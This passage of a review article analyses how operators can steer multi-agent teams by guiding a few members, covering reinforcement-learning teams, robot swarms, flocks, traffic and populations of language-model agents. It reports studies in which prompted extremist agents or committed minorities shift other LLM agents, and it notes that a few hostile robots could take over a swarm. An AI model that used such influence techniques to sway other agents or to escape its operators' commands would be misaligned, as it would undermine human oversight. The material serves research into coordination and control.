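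Guided teams did better at the task than unguided teams trained with the same algorithms. Independent learners, which a cycle should hurt most, improved the most. In navigation, with one guided agent, independent Q-learning, in which each agent separately estimates the value of its own actions, reached about the same task return as VDN, a method with centralised training. In Hanabi, independent learners with a guided player matched or beat centralised methods. These results fit the prediction from the relevance graphs, but they don't show that the cycle was gone. In Hanabi, the added reward had a weight of only 0.02 to 0.035, while each card played correctly adds one point to the score. At that weight, guidance can influence which of several equally good conventions the players adopt, but it could hardly make the guided player's best move independent of its partner's.

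To test whether the pre-policy network was needed, Liu and colleagues ran an ablation that removed it but kept the guided agent's added reward. The agent still scored well on the added goal, and its team still outperformed unguided teams at the task, but the full method did clearly better at the task. They conclude that the network helps the agent pursue the added goal without forgetting the main one. However, the network also gives the agent more parameters and an extra input, the added reward from the previous step, and the ablation doesn't show which of these makes the difference.

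The fixed landmark is probably the clearest case of guidance coordinating a team. Going to a predetermined landmark is not part of the task, and unguided agents showed no tendency to do it. Guiding one agent there still improved the team's results, which Liu and colleagues attribute to that agent's predictability. The farthest landmark is a less clear case, because unguided agents also moved towards it as they learned. Part of the benefit there may come from rewarding the agent for something that already helps with the task.

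The gains also depend on what the guided teams are compared with. Each agent in the guided teams had its own network. On the farthest-landmark and Chop tasks, these teams generally beat unguided teams built the same way by a wide margin, though the gap was smaller with one Hanabi algorithm. They often did only about as well as unguided teams whose members shared a single network.

### Guiding one agent or all of them

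Liu and colleagues report that guiding one agent worked better than global intervention, which steers every agent. Most of their comparison used two existing methods, LIIR and LAIES, which give every agent an extra reward. However, these methods don't pursue the same added goal, and Liu and colleagues left out a component of LAIES that needs access to the agents' joint actions during training. Their method did better than these two alternatives, but this is weak evidence that guiding one agent works better than guiding several.

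A fairer test applied the same pre-policy method to both Hanabi players. Guiding one player or both produced broadly similar task returns, but a player guided alone usually followed the convention more closely than the average player in a team where both were guided. Liu and colleagues suggest that players guided towards the same convention may duplicate or obstruct each other's moves. With four players, where coordination is harder, the team with one guided player scored significantly higher than the team with all four guided. The four-player test used only one learning algorithm.

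Which agent is guided can also matter. In a navigation team with one agent five times as fast as the other two, guiding a normal-speed agent gave modestly better results than guiding the fast one, which was the most capable. This is probably because the two slower agents had the most trouble coordinating with each other, and making one of them more predictable helped.

None of these experiments directly measures how the unguided agents changed. In Hanabi, the "5 Save" penalty applies to the guided player's own hints, and the player can avoid it by discarding or playing a card instead. The high and stable return on this added goal therefore doesn't by itself show that the partner changed, though Liu and colleagues take it as strong evidence that the team reached the desired equilibrium. The higher task score suggests that the partner did adapt, but some of the gain could come from the guided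 player alone. Pairing the trained guided player with a partner from an unguided team would help separate the two players' contributions. Agent-specific effects are a more general approach to this problem.

### Commanding the team after training

Despite these results, a command to one member of a team may not bring the rest into line once training has finished. Suppose both companies in the warehouse game have settled on speed and earn 5 each. If an operator now makes A save space and B keeps its policy, A earns 3 and B earns 6, so their total falls from 10 to 9. If B keeps learning, it will eventually find that saving space now earns it 9 instead of 6, and the total will rise to 18.

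In the experiments, the other agents could adapt throughout training, for up to a billion steps. That matches Hammond and colleagues' pre-policy case, whereas a command to a team whose policies are already fixed is post-policy. The experiments also needed access to every agent's training, even though only one agent received guidance. On a real highway, the surrounding cars come from different makers, and no one can retrain them all around one guided car.

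One set of tests did change the conditions after training, by adding noise to the players' beliefs about the cards in Hanabi, with The Chop as the added goal. When noise at a scale of 0.2 was present in both training and testing, guided teams kept their advantage. When noise appeared only in testing, at a scale of 0.02, guided teams earned about the same task return as unguided teams with a shared network, and had no significant advantage on The Chop over unguided teams with separate networks. When noise appeared only in training, at a scale of 0.05, guided teams kept their advantage on the task but lost most of it on The Chop. If a small unexpected change in what the agents perceive can have this effect, a new command that changes a teammate's behaviour might disrupt the team more.

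The assumption that the added goal does not reduce task performance also excludes many commands an operator would want to give. Keeping a robot out of an aisle while someone repairs the floor may well reduce deliveries. The unguided agents receive only the task reward, so they would have an incentive to offset the command instead of supporting it. Liu and colleagues tested only goals that were compatible with the task, so their results don't show what happens when the two conflict.

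Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes a complete and accurate diagram of how the agents interact, which may be hard to obtain in realistic settings. They also guided only one agent, which they chose by hand and kept the same throughout each experiment. They propose learning the diagrams from data, guiding several agents at once, and finding a principled way to choose which agents to guide. One possible criterion is empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next.

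*Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) studies what share of a large learning population a planner has to modify, and by how much, for the population's learning to select the equilibrium with the highest payoff. The planner changes some agents' attitude to risk, without changing the payoffs or restricting anyone's actions. Sometimes the population reaches that equilibrium without intervention. Otherwise, the required share does not shrink to zero as the population grows, so modifying a single agent would not be enough in a very large population. Success with one guided player in a group of two or four may therefore be little evidence that one would be enough in a fleet of thousands.

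### One person guiding several robots

A person can also guide a team in training by showing the agents what to do. *Enabling Multi-Robot Collaboration from Single-Human Guidance* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces HUMAC, a method in which one person switches between robots and takes over whichever one needs help. The robots play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena 50 metres across. The hiders move at 8 metres per second and the seekers at only 5, so seekers that simply chase the nearest hider usually fail. The person steers one seeker at a time, for example to cut off an escape route, while the others chase the nearest hider.

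The seekers first learn from a large set of recorded games in which every seeker follows the chasing rule. In the most successful version, a network learns to predict the whole team's actions from what one seeker sees. Ji and colleagues then freeze the part of the network that interprets the scene and train the part that picks actions, first on the recorded games and then on 40 minutes of games with human guidance. Each training batch draws equally on moments when the person intervened and moments when they didn't, so that the seekers don't lose the ability to chase.

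In games with three seekers and three hiders, seekers following the chasing rule succeeded 36.4% of the time and fully trained seekers 86.0%. Human guidance accounts for only part of that difference. A policy that learned only from the chasing games, but predicted a seeker's position five steps ahead instead of one, succeeded in 66.4% of games, and fine-tuning it on the human data did not improve it (66.0%). The demonstrations helped only once the network had learned to represent teammates' behaviour. More guidance led to larger gains. In games with two seekers and one hider, where one seeker used the chasing rule, 10 minutes of guidance raised success by 22% over the policy without human data, and 40 minutes by 43%.

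Those mixed teams are closer to partial control than anything in Liu and colleagues' experiments, because one seeker's policy stays fixed while its partner trains. Two chasers caught a single hider in 31.6% of games, while a chaser paired with a trained seeker did so in 78.7%. When Ji and colleagues removed the teammate's position from the visual input, success fell to 66%, so the trained seeker was relying on its partner's position. It had learned to work with a partner that followed the same rule throughout training.

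Ji and colleagues repeated the experiment with small wheeled robots in a five-metre arena, using 45 minutes of human guidance. With three robots on each side, teams that mixed fully trained seekers with seekers trained only on the chasing games won 16 of 20 games, compared with 11 for the chasing rule. With two seekers and one hider, the result was 12 wins to 11, a difference too small to mean much in 20 games.

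HUMAC needs far less experience than a billion steps of trial and error, but it requires more control over the team. The operator can take over any seeker, and the resulting policy can run on all of them, so the operator shows the robots how to cooperate instead of guiding one and leaving the rest to work out how to respond. Ji and colleagues do not resolve how a small group of people could guide a large swarm, where one person could not take over enough robots to demonstrate every role.

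## How a command spreads through flocks, robot swarms and traffic

An operator may be able to steer a large swarm by commanding a few of its members if the rest follow simple rules for responding to their neighbours. An operator who knows those rules and which agents can sense each other can calculate how a command will spread.

### The leader-follower model

In the standard model, each follower keeps moving towards its neighbours. If xᵢ is the position of follower i, then

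dxᵢ/dt = Σ (xⱼ − xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the agents j that follower i can sense. A follower with one neighbour 2 metres ahead and another 1 metre behind moves forward at a speed of 1. A leader ignores the rule. The operator sets its position directly, and the followers treat it like any other neighbour. If a single leader stands still in a connected group, all the followers eventually gather where it is.

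Bringing followers to other arrangements is harder. A network is controllable if the operator can move the followers from any set of positions to any other in finite time, assuming no limit on how the leader moves. *Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems from a Graph-Theoretic Perspective* (Rahmani, Ji and colleagues, 2009) shows that controllability depends on both the network and the leader's place in it.

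Three agents in a line are enough to see why. Put the leader in the middle at position u, with followers at a and b on either side. Then da/dt = u − a and db/dt = u − b. Subtracting one from the other gives

d(a − b)/dt = −(a − b)

and u has dropped out. If the two ends start 6 metres apart, they will be 2.2 metres apart after one unit of time wherever the leader goes. If they start together, nothing the leader does can separate them.

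When the leader is at one end, in the order leader, a, b, the equations become da/dt = (u − a) + (b − a) and db/dt = a − b. The leader now affects b only through a, and the operator can exploit the delay. Suppose both followers start at 0 and the operator wants a at 1 and b at −1. In that arrangement b moves forward at a speed of 2, so the leader has to pull both followers back past −1 and then swing forward, timed so that b passes −1 on its way up just as a reaches 1. Controllability means only that the leader can bring the followers to this arrangement, which they hold for an instant. They can rest only at the position of a leader that has stopped.

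Rahmani and colleagues prove that a single leader cannot fully control a network if swapping some of the followers would leave all the connections unchanged, including those to the leader. A ring with one leader always has this symmetry. Adding connections can reduce the leader's control. Egerstedt, Martini and colleagues (2012) note in *Interacting with networks* that one leader can control only the average position of the group if every agent senses every other. The operator would have to lead all but one of the agents to control such a network fully.

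A network can be uncontrollable even without symmetry. A line of six agents is uncontrollable when the leader is second in line, although Rahmani and colleagues state that a line with an even number of agents is controllable from any position. With the positions numbered 1 to 6, x₁ − x₃ − x₄ + x₆ shrinks at the same fixed rate as the gap between the two ends did above, whatever the leader does. Egerstedt and colleagues report that when several chains of followers hang from one leader, the network is uncontrollable if the length of every chain is one more than a multiple of three. This result covers the six-agent line, where the chains have lengths 1 and 4.

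Extra leaders help if they can move independently. *A Tight Lower Bound on the Controllability of Networks with Multiple Leaders* (2012) uses the followers' distances from the leaders to calculate a lower bound on how much of the network the leaders can control. Extra leaders may not help if all the leaders receive the same signal. *Strongly uncontrollable network topologies* (2019) describes networks that remain uncontrollable whichever agents receive that signal.

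The model also has no limit on sensing range, and adding one shows when a group will split. Suppose a leader at the head of a line of n followers moves at a steady speed v. To keep up, the last follower must trail the one ahead of it by a distance of v. The one in front of it must trail by 2v, because the last follower holds it back, and the first must trail the leader by nv. If agents can sense only up to a distance R, the leader will lose the whole line once its speed exceeds R/n. With ten followers and a range of 20 metres, that is 2 metres per unit of time. A leader in the middle, with five followers on each side, could go twice as fast, but it could not drive apart followers in matching positions on the two sides. Rahmani and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, in which a well-connected leader brings a group into agreement faster but is more likely to create a symmetry that limits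 control.

### Turning a flock from inside

In a flock, each agent's neighbours change as it moves. In a common model, every agent moves at the same constant speed and turns towards the average heading of the agents within a certain radius. Cohen and Agmon (2020), in *Converging to a Desired Orientation in a Flock of Agents*, prove that adding just one agent that always faces the desired direction will eventually turn a connected flock that way, though agents that drift out of range can still be lost.

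Katie Genter and Peter Stone looked for faster methods, treating the flock as a problem in ad hoc teamwork. They called the agents under their control influencing agents. The simplest kind always faces the goal. A second kind simulates one step for each heading it could take and picks the heading that brings its neighbours closest to the goal. A third kind does this in pairs. The two kinds that looked ahead did better than the first in a small arena, 150 units across, where agents that left on one side reappeared on the other.

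*Influencing Flock Formation in Low-Density Settings* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) found the reverse ranking in a sparse flock, where influencing agents that simply faced the goal got half the flock facing the same way sooner than agents that looked ahead. The experiments added between 10 and 100 influencing agents to 300 flock members in an arena 1,000 units across. Flock members could sense only 10 units, so each started with about 0.1 neighbours on average.

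Suppose a follower is flying east and the goal is north. In this model, a follower turns halfway towards its neighbours' average heading. If the influencing agent is its only neighbour, facing north will turn the follower north-east, while facing almost due west will turn it almost north in a single step. But if the follower has other neighbours that are also flying east, one step isn't enough. The influencing agent has to keep flying west while the flock flies east, and they are soon out of each other's range. The agent moves no faster than the flock, so it can't catch up, and in a sparse arena it may take a long time to find another one.

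Fu and colleagues proposed "follow-then-influence" instead. The influencing agents first behave like ordinary members and join the small flocks that form naturally. Once they estimate that enough members are connected to them, they all turn to a common heading and hold it. This method was a couple of hundred steps faster than any of the others. But its common heading was the average of the flock members' headings at that moment, whereas the other methods aimed for a direction set in advance. Some of the improvement may come from this easier goal, so an operator who needs the flock to go in a particular direction may not get all of it. Agents that switched to looking ahead after the following stage took almost ten times as long as those that held a fixed heading.

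The influencing agents' starting positions made almost no difference in this arena, because even a well-placed agent rarely began with more than one neighbour. Starting positions mattered more in an open field, where the flock started inside a circle of radius 500 and agents could leave for good. Influencing agents placed around a ring of radius 750 did worst. Some flock members slipped through the gaps, and the rest had already formed flocks by the time they reached the ring, which made them harder to turn. Preliminary tests suggested that follow-then-influence is less effective than faster-turning methods in small, dense arenas, so the best method seems to depend on how easily an influencing agent that has lost its neighbours can find new ones.

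### Leaders and stakeholders

*Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* (Goodrich, Sujit and colleagues, 2011) compares several ways of influencing a simulated school of fish. Each fish avoids others that are very close, aligns with those a little farther away and approaches more distant ones. A leader attracts nearby fish and a predator repels them. In one set of trials, fish were under a leader's influence about 75% of the time. They were under a predator's influence less than about a third of the time, because they fled out of its range. A predator was useful mainly for splitting a school or keeping it away from dangerous areas.

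The leaders in those trials had an advantage because a built-in rule made the fish stop responding to one another and follow any leader nearby. When Goodrich and colleagues removed the rule and made the leader one influence among many, the fish tended either to ignore the leaders or to split into separate groups.

Goodrich and colleagues then tried stakeholders, which influence the group and are influenced by it. A stakeholder works out where an ordinary fish would go and adds a somewhat weaker pull towards the operator's target. In a test with about 50 ordinary fish, one or two leaders or stakeholders made little difference to where the group ended up. Three of either kind shifted it slightly towards the target. With five or more, stakeholders brought the group closer than leaders did, and more consistently. The stakeholders' real advantage was probably larger, because the group's average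 position included the leaders, which all went straight to the target.

A command to move can also change a group's shape. When 30 or 50 leaders moved away from a ring of 80 circling fish, the ring had trouble keeping up. The fish stopped circling, swam after the leaders in parallel, and formed a ring again once they caught up. The group did not split because the fish in these trials could sense one another at any distance.

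*Human-Swarm Interactions Based on Managing Attractors* (Brown, Kerman and Goodrich, 2014) used stakeholders to change a swarm's shape. Its 100 simulated agents could either circle in a ring or travel as a flock, with settings that made both about equally likely from a random start. The stakeholders received a command for 200 seconds, and the swarm then ran for 50 seconds without one. Drawing the stakeholders towards a distant point turned a ring into a flock, but the stakeholders pulled ahead and stretched the flock, which usually became a ring again when the command ended. Changing the stakeholders' headings instead produced a flock that lasted. Because both methods formed a flock at first, an operator would have had to keep watching after the command ended to see whether the change lasted.

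The number of stakeholders needed rose steeply as Brown and colleagues increased the swarm from 100 agents to 400. It stayed roughly constant when they changed the ordinary agents' rule so that any agent sensing a stakeholder aligned with and approached only stakeholders. The changed rule also makes it easier for a few faulty or hostile robots to take over the swarm. Requiring an agent to sense several stakeholders before it responds reduces that risk, but the operator then needs more stakeholders.

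### Human operators

In most of these experiments a program gave the commands, but in *Human Control of Robot Swarms with Dynamic Leaders* (Walker, Amraii and colleagues, 2014) people did. They guided a simulated swarm to goals that appeared during the task, using leaders that were also chosen during the task. The selection method guaranteed that every robot was within one, two or three links of a leader, depending on the condition. Operators reached far fewer goals when the maximum distance rose from one link to two, but there was no significant difference between two and three. A companion study, *Control of Swarms with Multiple Leader Agents* (Walker, Amraii and colleagues, 2014), found no significant further drop at four. An operator who cannot put a leader next to every robot may therefore lose little by using even fewer leaders, although sensing errors caused more trouble when leaders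 were sparse.

Leaders can also make a swarm less dependent on its link to the operator. In a simulation of 100 robots by Goodrich and colleagues, performance fell slowly as more of the operator's messages were lost, even when just 1% got through, because a leader that had received its instructions could carry them out alone. Performance fell much faster when the operator had to attract the robots by messaging them directly. The simulation assumed perfect communication between robots. *A review of human swarm interaction* (Barca, 2026) reports that one person has supervised 174 ground and air vehicles, but still lists poor communications among the problems that need more research.

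It can also help to wait before giving a second command. *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, by Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, defines this effect, called neglect benevolence, as an improvement in performance when the operator delays input. Brown and colleagues found an example when they tried to turn a flock into a ring by changing the stakeholders' headings. During the command, the stakeholders often circled in opposite directions, which kept the ring from forming. Once the command ended, they resolved the conflict without further input and the ring formed. An operator who responded to the conflict with another command might have prolonged it. The three-agent line shows a simpler reason to wait, because the gap between its two ends closes at a rate that commands to the leader in the middle cannot change.

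Ashcraft and colleagues also tested what happens when an operator has too much influence. Their simulated swarm, modelled on honeybees looking for a nest, had to choose the best of several sites. In one test, the best site lay behind traps that the simulated operator did not know about. With a weak beacon, which attracted only exploring robots that passed near it, the swarm lost at most 21% of its robots. With a stronger beacon, which also sent robots out from their base, the swarm lost at least 80%.

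Sometimes the operator cannot add leaders or stakeholders to the group. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, 2026) describes a virtual-reality study in which 24 people used a robot sheepdog to drive 25 simulated animals into a pen. The animals followed flocking rules and moved away from the dog. Participants either steered the dog with a joystick or gave it commands such as "flank left", "drive" and "stop", which it carried out by itself. In 90-second trials, they penned an average of 20 animals with the commands and 10 with the joystick. They also rated the commands as less work (9.66 versus 11.87 on a 21-point scale).

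When people used commands instead of the joystick, the software continually recalculated where the dog should stand, using the positions of the pen and every animal. The study therefore shows the value of this automated positioning at least as much as the value of higher-level orders. When the animals were less inclined to stay together, the flock split into smaller groups and people penned fewer animals. The software ignored groups of fewer than three when it calculated the flock's centre, so that one straggler would not draw the dog away from the rest. Ten of the 24 participants still preferred the joystick, and 14 suggested combining the two.

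### Traffic

Traffic provides a physical test in which nobody programmed how the followers respond. On a single lane, drivers respond mainly to the car in front, so a command to one car spreads backwards. Raphael Stern and colleagues tested this in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2018), with just over 20 cars on a circular track. Waves of braking appeared without any obstacle because each driver slightly overreacted to the car ahead. The researchers then had one car hold a steadier speed, using the gap in front of it to absorb changes in the speed of the car ahead. The waves died down, and fuel consumption across all the cars fell by up to about 40%.

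This works most easily on a ring, where nobody can overtake and the controlled car affects every other driver, including the one in front of it. In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium tried the idea on an open motorway near Nashville, with 100 cars using modified cruise control in rush-hour traffic. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), by members of the team, reports that drivers close behind a controlled car used less fuel on average than those farther back. We would expect this if the controlled cars were smoothing the traffic, but the evidence is weaker than on the ring because drivers could change lanes, and those close behind a controlled car may already have been in different traffic.

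### When the followers' rules are learned

The calculations for the averaging model depend on details that an operator may not know about trained agents. In the line with the leader in the middle, the leader could not separate the two ends because both responded to it equally. If one end responds twice as strongly, so that db/dt = 2(u − b), the leader can separate them. Two agents that learned different roles in training could easily differ in this way, and a map of who senses whom would not show it.

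In the averaging model, if the leader moves twice as far, followers that start at rest beside it also move twice as far, so one small test would predict the effect of a much larger command. A robot with a learned policy doesn't have to respond proportionally. It might follow a teammate that drifts slightly off course but abandon one that turns around, because in training a teammate only turned around when it had failed. Agents built on language models don't have to respond proportionally either, and it may be unclear whether a few steered members will sway the rest or be ignored.

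Finally, the models assume that followers keep the same rule throughout a command. Fu and colleagues' influencing agents could blend in because the flock treated them like any other member. Followers that keep learning could recognise a steered agent by its unusual behaviour, and then follow it more closely or stop responding to it. The operator would then have to measure the flock's response again, because the followers' rule would have changed.

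## How a command spreads through teams of language-model agents

Suppose an operator tells one of five coding agents to save a project's data in a new format. The other four learn of the change only if the first agent mentions it or if they open a file it has already converted. Either way, the command reaches them as text. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists the inputs that a language model turns into such an agent's response in each round: a prompt describing its role, its own memory, the task, and whatever it has received from other agents.

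In the averaging model of a swarm, a neighbour's position always has the same weight, but a message's influence on a language model varies. A message may influence one model and not another, or influence a model only for the first few rounds. An agent can also reply to a message without carrying out the request in it.

### From receiving an instruction to acting on it

*When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein and colleagues, 2026) separates four events that are easy to confuse. An agent receives an instruction when the text becomes visible to it, acknowledges the instruction by recording that it has seen the text, adopts it by changing its own goal, and relays it by sending a copy to a teammate. An agent can acknowledge, adopt or relay an instruction without doing the other two.

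In one example, two agents are repairing a water network when an authorised update tells them to deliver bottled water instead, while still keeping off a protected route. Agent A receives the update, replies "Understood" and carries on with the repair. Agent B also carries on, but it has lost its connection and couldn't have known to change course. The two look the same from outside. If both finish the delivery later, the final result won't show the work they wasted on the repair.

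Kim and colleagues built a simulation with three agents, each of which has a repair task, a delivery task and a duty that still applies after any change of goal. Each agent takes one action per time step, and most episodes last 18 steps. They disturbed the team in six ways, with six timings for each. The table shows how many episodes scripted agents completed when they acknowledged, adopted and relayed authorised changes, and how many when they adopted the changes but never relayed them.

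| Disturbance | What happens | With relaying | Without relaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The goal changes, and only one agent receives the notice | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Retained constraint | The goal changes, but earlier duties and a ban on a shortcut remain | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Condition | The usual route closes and the goal stays the same | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False authority | An unauthorised notice claims that a human has changed the goal | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
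| Membership | One agent joins and another leaves while notices are delayed | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Partition | One agent loses contact during a change of goal and later reconnects | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Relaying sometimes failed because the only agent that knew of the change could leave before its messages went out. The script also wasted turns. A more efficient script sent copies to every teammate before adopting or acknowledging anything, and avoided duplicates. It completed 35 of the 36 episodes, compared with 24 for the first script. When each action takes a turn, an agent that stops to acknowledge an order delays warning its teammates.

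Kim and colleagues got much worse results when they used a small open language model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, for all three agents. The model could acknowledge, adopt or forward a notice when told in plain words to do just one of these. When asked to do all three in order, it acknowledged the notice three times. In full episodes with a change of goal, the agent that received the notice neither adopted it nor passed it on. But the model also failed to finish episodes in which the goal stayed the same, so these failures are weak evidence about how it handles a new command.

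Kim and colleagues then added software that summarised the model's tasks and removed pointless actions from its menu. This was enough for the model to complete episodes with a fixed goal. In a trial with a changing goal, the assisted model began its own delivery before it had told both teammates about the change. They responded with a guard that blocks an agent's own work until it has notified everyone who needs to know, though the model still has to choose to send the notice.

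The team finished all four new test cases with the guard and one without it. It finished none when given either a general reminder to coordinate or advice about routes. In one case, the model without the guard sent its first message a step earlier than the model with it, but one teammate never heard about the change. With the guard, both teammates received the notice and the team finished.

Each of these four cases had one language model and two scripted teammates, so they test whether a model passes a command on, but not how other models react to it. The scripted teammates adopted every authorised notice, which Qwen3 had failed to do when left to itself.

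### A few extreme agents among many

Chen and colleagues studied how agents respond to attempts to influence them, with language models in every role. Their framework, EXAM, places agents with fixed extreme views in a larger group. They linked 104 agents in a network where each had about six neighbours, and used prompts to make five of them extremists. In an election scenario, the five always gave the most extreme answer to six questions on a seven-point scale, such as how willing they were to share an unverified claim of fraud. The researchers also prompted the five to recruit others. The remaining 99 had ordinary personas and kept a diary of their beliefs.

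The group's average answer moved towards the extremists by 2.78 points with GPT-5.5, 2.86 with Qwen3.6-Plus and 2.89 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but only 0.90 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These averages include the five extremists, who start about 4.1 points from the group's initial average and so raise it by about 0.2 points (5/104 × 4.1) even if nobody else moves. That is 7% of the published figure for the first three models and 22% for Claude. The 99 ordinary agents shifted by an average of 2.7 to 2.8 points with the first three models and 0.74 with Claude.

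Claude ended with a smaller shift than the other models, but the extremists did influence it at first. After one round, its average had moved by 2.5 points, almost as far as the others, so an operator who checked then would have seen little difference between the four models. Claude's shift fell to 1.1 points in the second round and 0.9 by the fifth. The runs with the other models ended after two rounds, because Chen and colleagues stopped each run once answers had nearly stopped changing.

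How much of the shift the extremists caused is less clear, because Chen and colleagues compared the final answers with a survey taken before the agents interacted, not with a group that interacted without extremists. In a financial-crisis scenario, the ordinary agents moved by 2.79, 2.80 and 2.76 points with one, five and ten extremists. Perhaps a single extremist's message soon reached everyone. But the shifts would also be similar if several rounds of attention to the crisis made the agents more alarmed even without an extremist.

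Where the extremists were placed also made little difference in most of the tests. In an epidemic scenario, Chen and colleagues placed the five extremists randomly, in the best-connected positions or in a cluster. When agents kept spreading the message indefinitely, the average shift was between 3.11 and 3.16 points for all three placements. When agents could stop spreading it, the shift was 3.66 points with the best-connected positions and 3.15 with random placement.

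The prisoner's dilemma experiment has a better baseline, because Chen and colleagues also ran it without extremists. Every agent played each of its neighbours for five rounds, and the five extremists always defected. Adding the extremists lowered cooperation from 95.4% to 83.0% with GPT-5.5 and from 77.9% to 65.4% with GLM-4.7. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average payoff fell by more than 30%.

The extremists' own defection accounts for some of the fall. If they have an average number of neighbours, they make 4.8% of all moves, which accounts for about 4.6 points of GPT-5.5's 12.4-point fall. Their opponents make another 4.8% of the moves, so retaliation against the extremists can account for at most 4.6 more. That leaves about 3 points for games between two ordinary agents, and the same calculation for GLM-4.7 leaves 5. Defection could spread to those games because each ordinary agent kept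 a short memory of whether cooperating felt safe, based on all its games in the round. But with only three runs per condition, some of the 3-point remainder could be chance.

### Conventions and committed minorities

Agents that need to agree with one another may resist a new behaviour until enough of them have switched. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested this with the naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Each agent sees its own last five interactions, and its prompt does not mention a larger group. Populations of 24 agents settled on a shared name with all four models tested.

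They then added a committed minority of agents that always used a different name. The whole population switched to that name if the minority exceeded a certain size, called the critical mass, while a smaller minority left the population in a mixed state. The critical mass depended on the model and on the two names. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports that it ranged from 2% to 67% of the population in these experiments, compared with 25% in an experiment with people.

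Testing one agent alone may not show which names are hard to displace. In some trials, agents had no preference between two names on their first move but leaned towards one by their third, as they built up different histories of success and failure. The population then usually settled on that name, and it took a larger minority to displace it.

Passaro and colleagues moved the game onto networks of 10,000 agents. Running that many live models would cost too much, so they used tables of how likely each of four models is to pick each name after every possible memory of five interactions. Earlier tests had shown that these tables closely reproduce the behaviour of live models. With only two names and a short memory, the game was simple enough to simulate without calling the model, although Chen and colleagues argue that effects in such groups cannot be calculated before the agents interact.

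On the network with the most uneven connections, the median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they held the least-connected positions. If an agent meets others in proportion to its number of connections, the best-connected 2.5% account for about 16% of all participation in meetings, because they average 55 neighbours, compared with 8.6 across the network. A random 16% of agents also accounts for 16%, and the least-connected 35% for about 17%. How often the rest of the population meets a committed agent seems to matter more than how many committed agents there are.

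This may also explain why placement mattered so little in EXAM. Most agents there had close to six neighbours, so even the best-connected agents had few extra contacts.

For most of the models that Passaro and colleagues tested, a minority could overturn a convention more easily on a network than in a population where anyone can meet anyone. A threshold measured in such a population could therefore make a networked team look more stable than it is. Small teams can also differ from the predictions of a mean-field model, which replaces individual meetings with the population's average behaviour. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that the critical mass approaches the model's predicted value as the population grows.

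### Which model receives the command

If a team mixes several models, the operator's choice of which model to steer can affect the outcome. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a naming game with eight agents from each of three models in the same family, one large, one medium and one small. Each agent remembered the last 20 labels it had heard. The researchers first filled each agent's memory with a meaningless label, such as "fmhja", using the same label for all agents of the same model. Every agent was then free to switch labels. This resembles a command that an operator gives once and does not enforce.

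In all seven families, the strongest model's label won most often. In contests between two models, Claude Opus 5 beat Haiku 4.5 in 81% of trials and GPT-5 beat GPT-5 mini in 67%. Three models of similar size from different families won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, with no clear leader.

Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to how strongly a model favours the majority label in its memory. When one label makes up 60% of its memory, an agent that repeats what it has heard will give that label 60% of the time. They estimate that the smallest Gemma 4 model would give it 72% of the time and the largest 77%. The larger model keeps its starting label for longer, and the other agents gradually shift towards that label. A committed agent is the extreme case, because nothing it hears changes its label.

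The researchers estimated this tendency from the same games whose winners it is meant to explain, so its agreement with the results is more a consistency check than a test. They conjecture that larger models behave this way because they are better at learning from examples in their prompts. Still, the result gives an operator a reason to steer the stronger members of a mixed team, at least when the agents' only information is one another's choices.

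### Influence through a shared record

Agents can also influence one another without exchanging messages. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues had agents recommend songs one after another. Each agent saw 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some runs, agents also saw how many recommendations each song had already received. The design follows Music Lab, an experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs with or without seeing earlier download counts.

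Hashemi and colleagues showed agents how often each song had been recommended, listing the songs either in random order or with the most recommended first. They ran eight separate populations of 720 agents for each of 13 models in each condition, and compared both conditions with agents that saw no counts. Showing the counts made the results match the agents' independent choices less closely for every model, and populations of the same model ended up with different favourites. The choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did for all 13 models when the most recommended songs came first, and for 12 when the order was random.

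Those 30 agents are about 4% of a population. An operator who controlled them might be able to decide much of what the others recommend without sending any messages. But Hashemi and colleagues did not steer any agents, and the early differences in their study arose by chance among songs that some agents liked. If an operator commanded the 30 agents to promote a song with poor lyrics, later agents might not follow, because they read the lyrics before recommending a song.

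They also checked whether a population corrects an unrepresentative start. In Music Lab, the ranking moved closer to people's independent preferences over time in 15 of 16 populations. In the language-model populations, the ranking could move closer or further away, and when the most recommended songs came first, the average change was close to zero. The comparison is loose because people listened to music while the models read lyrics, and people could sample as many songs as they liked.

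Reasoning models and models with higher scores on general benchmarks herded less than others. This seems to conflict with the naming games, where stronger models were more likely to favour the majority in their memory. The difference may be that models could judge the lyrics in the song task, whereas the labels in the naming games had no meaning. A capable model might rely on other agents' choices when it has no other information and give them less weight when it does.

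### Changing who can see whom

The spread of a behaviour also depends on which agents can observe it. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, play six games for 20 rounds. By default, each agent knew its own history and a summary of the group's last result. The experimenters could add up to 90 links, each letting one agent see another's past actions. They gave no agent a command, so by the earlier distinction they were changing the environment, not steering part of the team.

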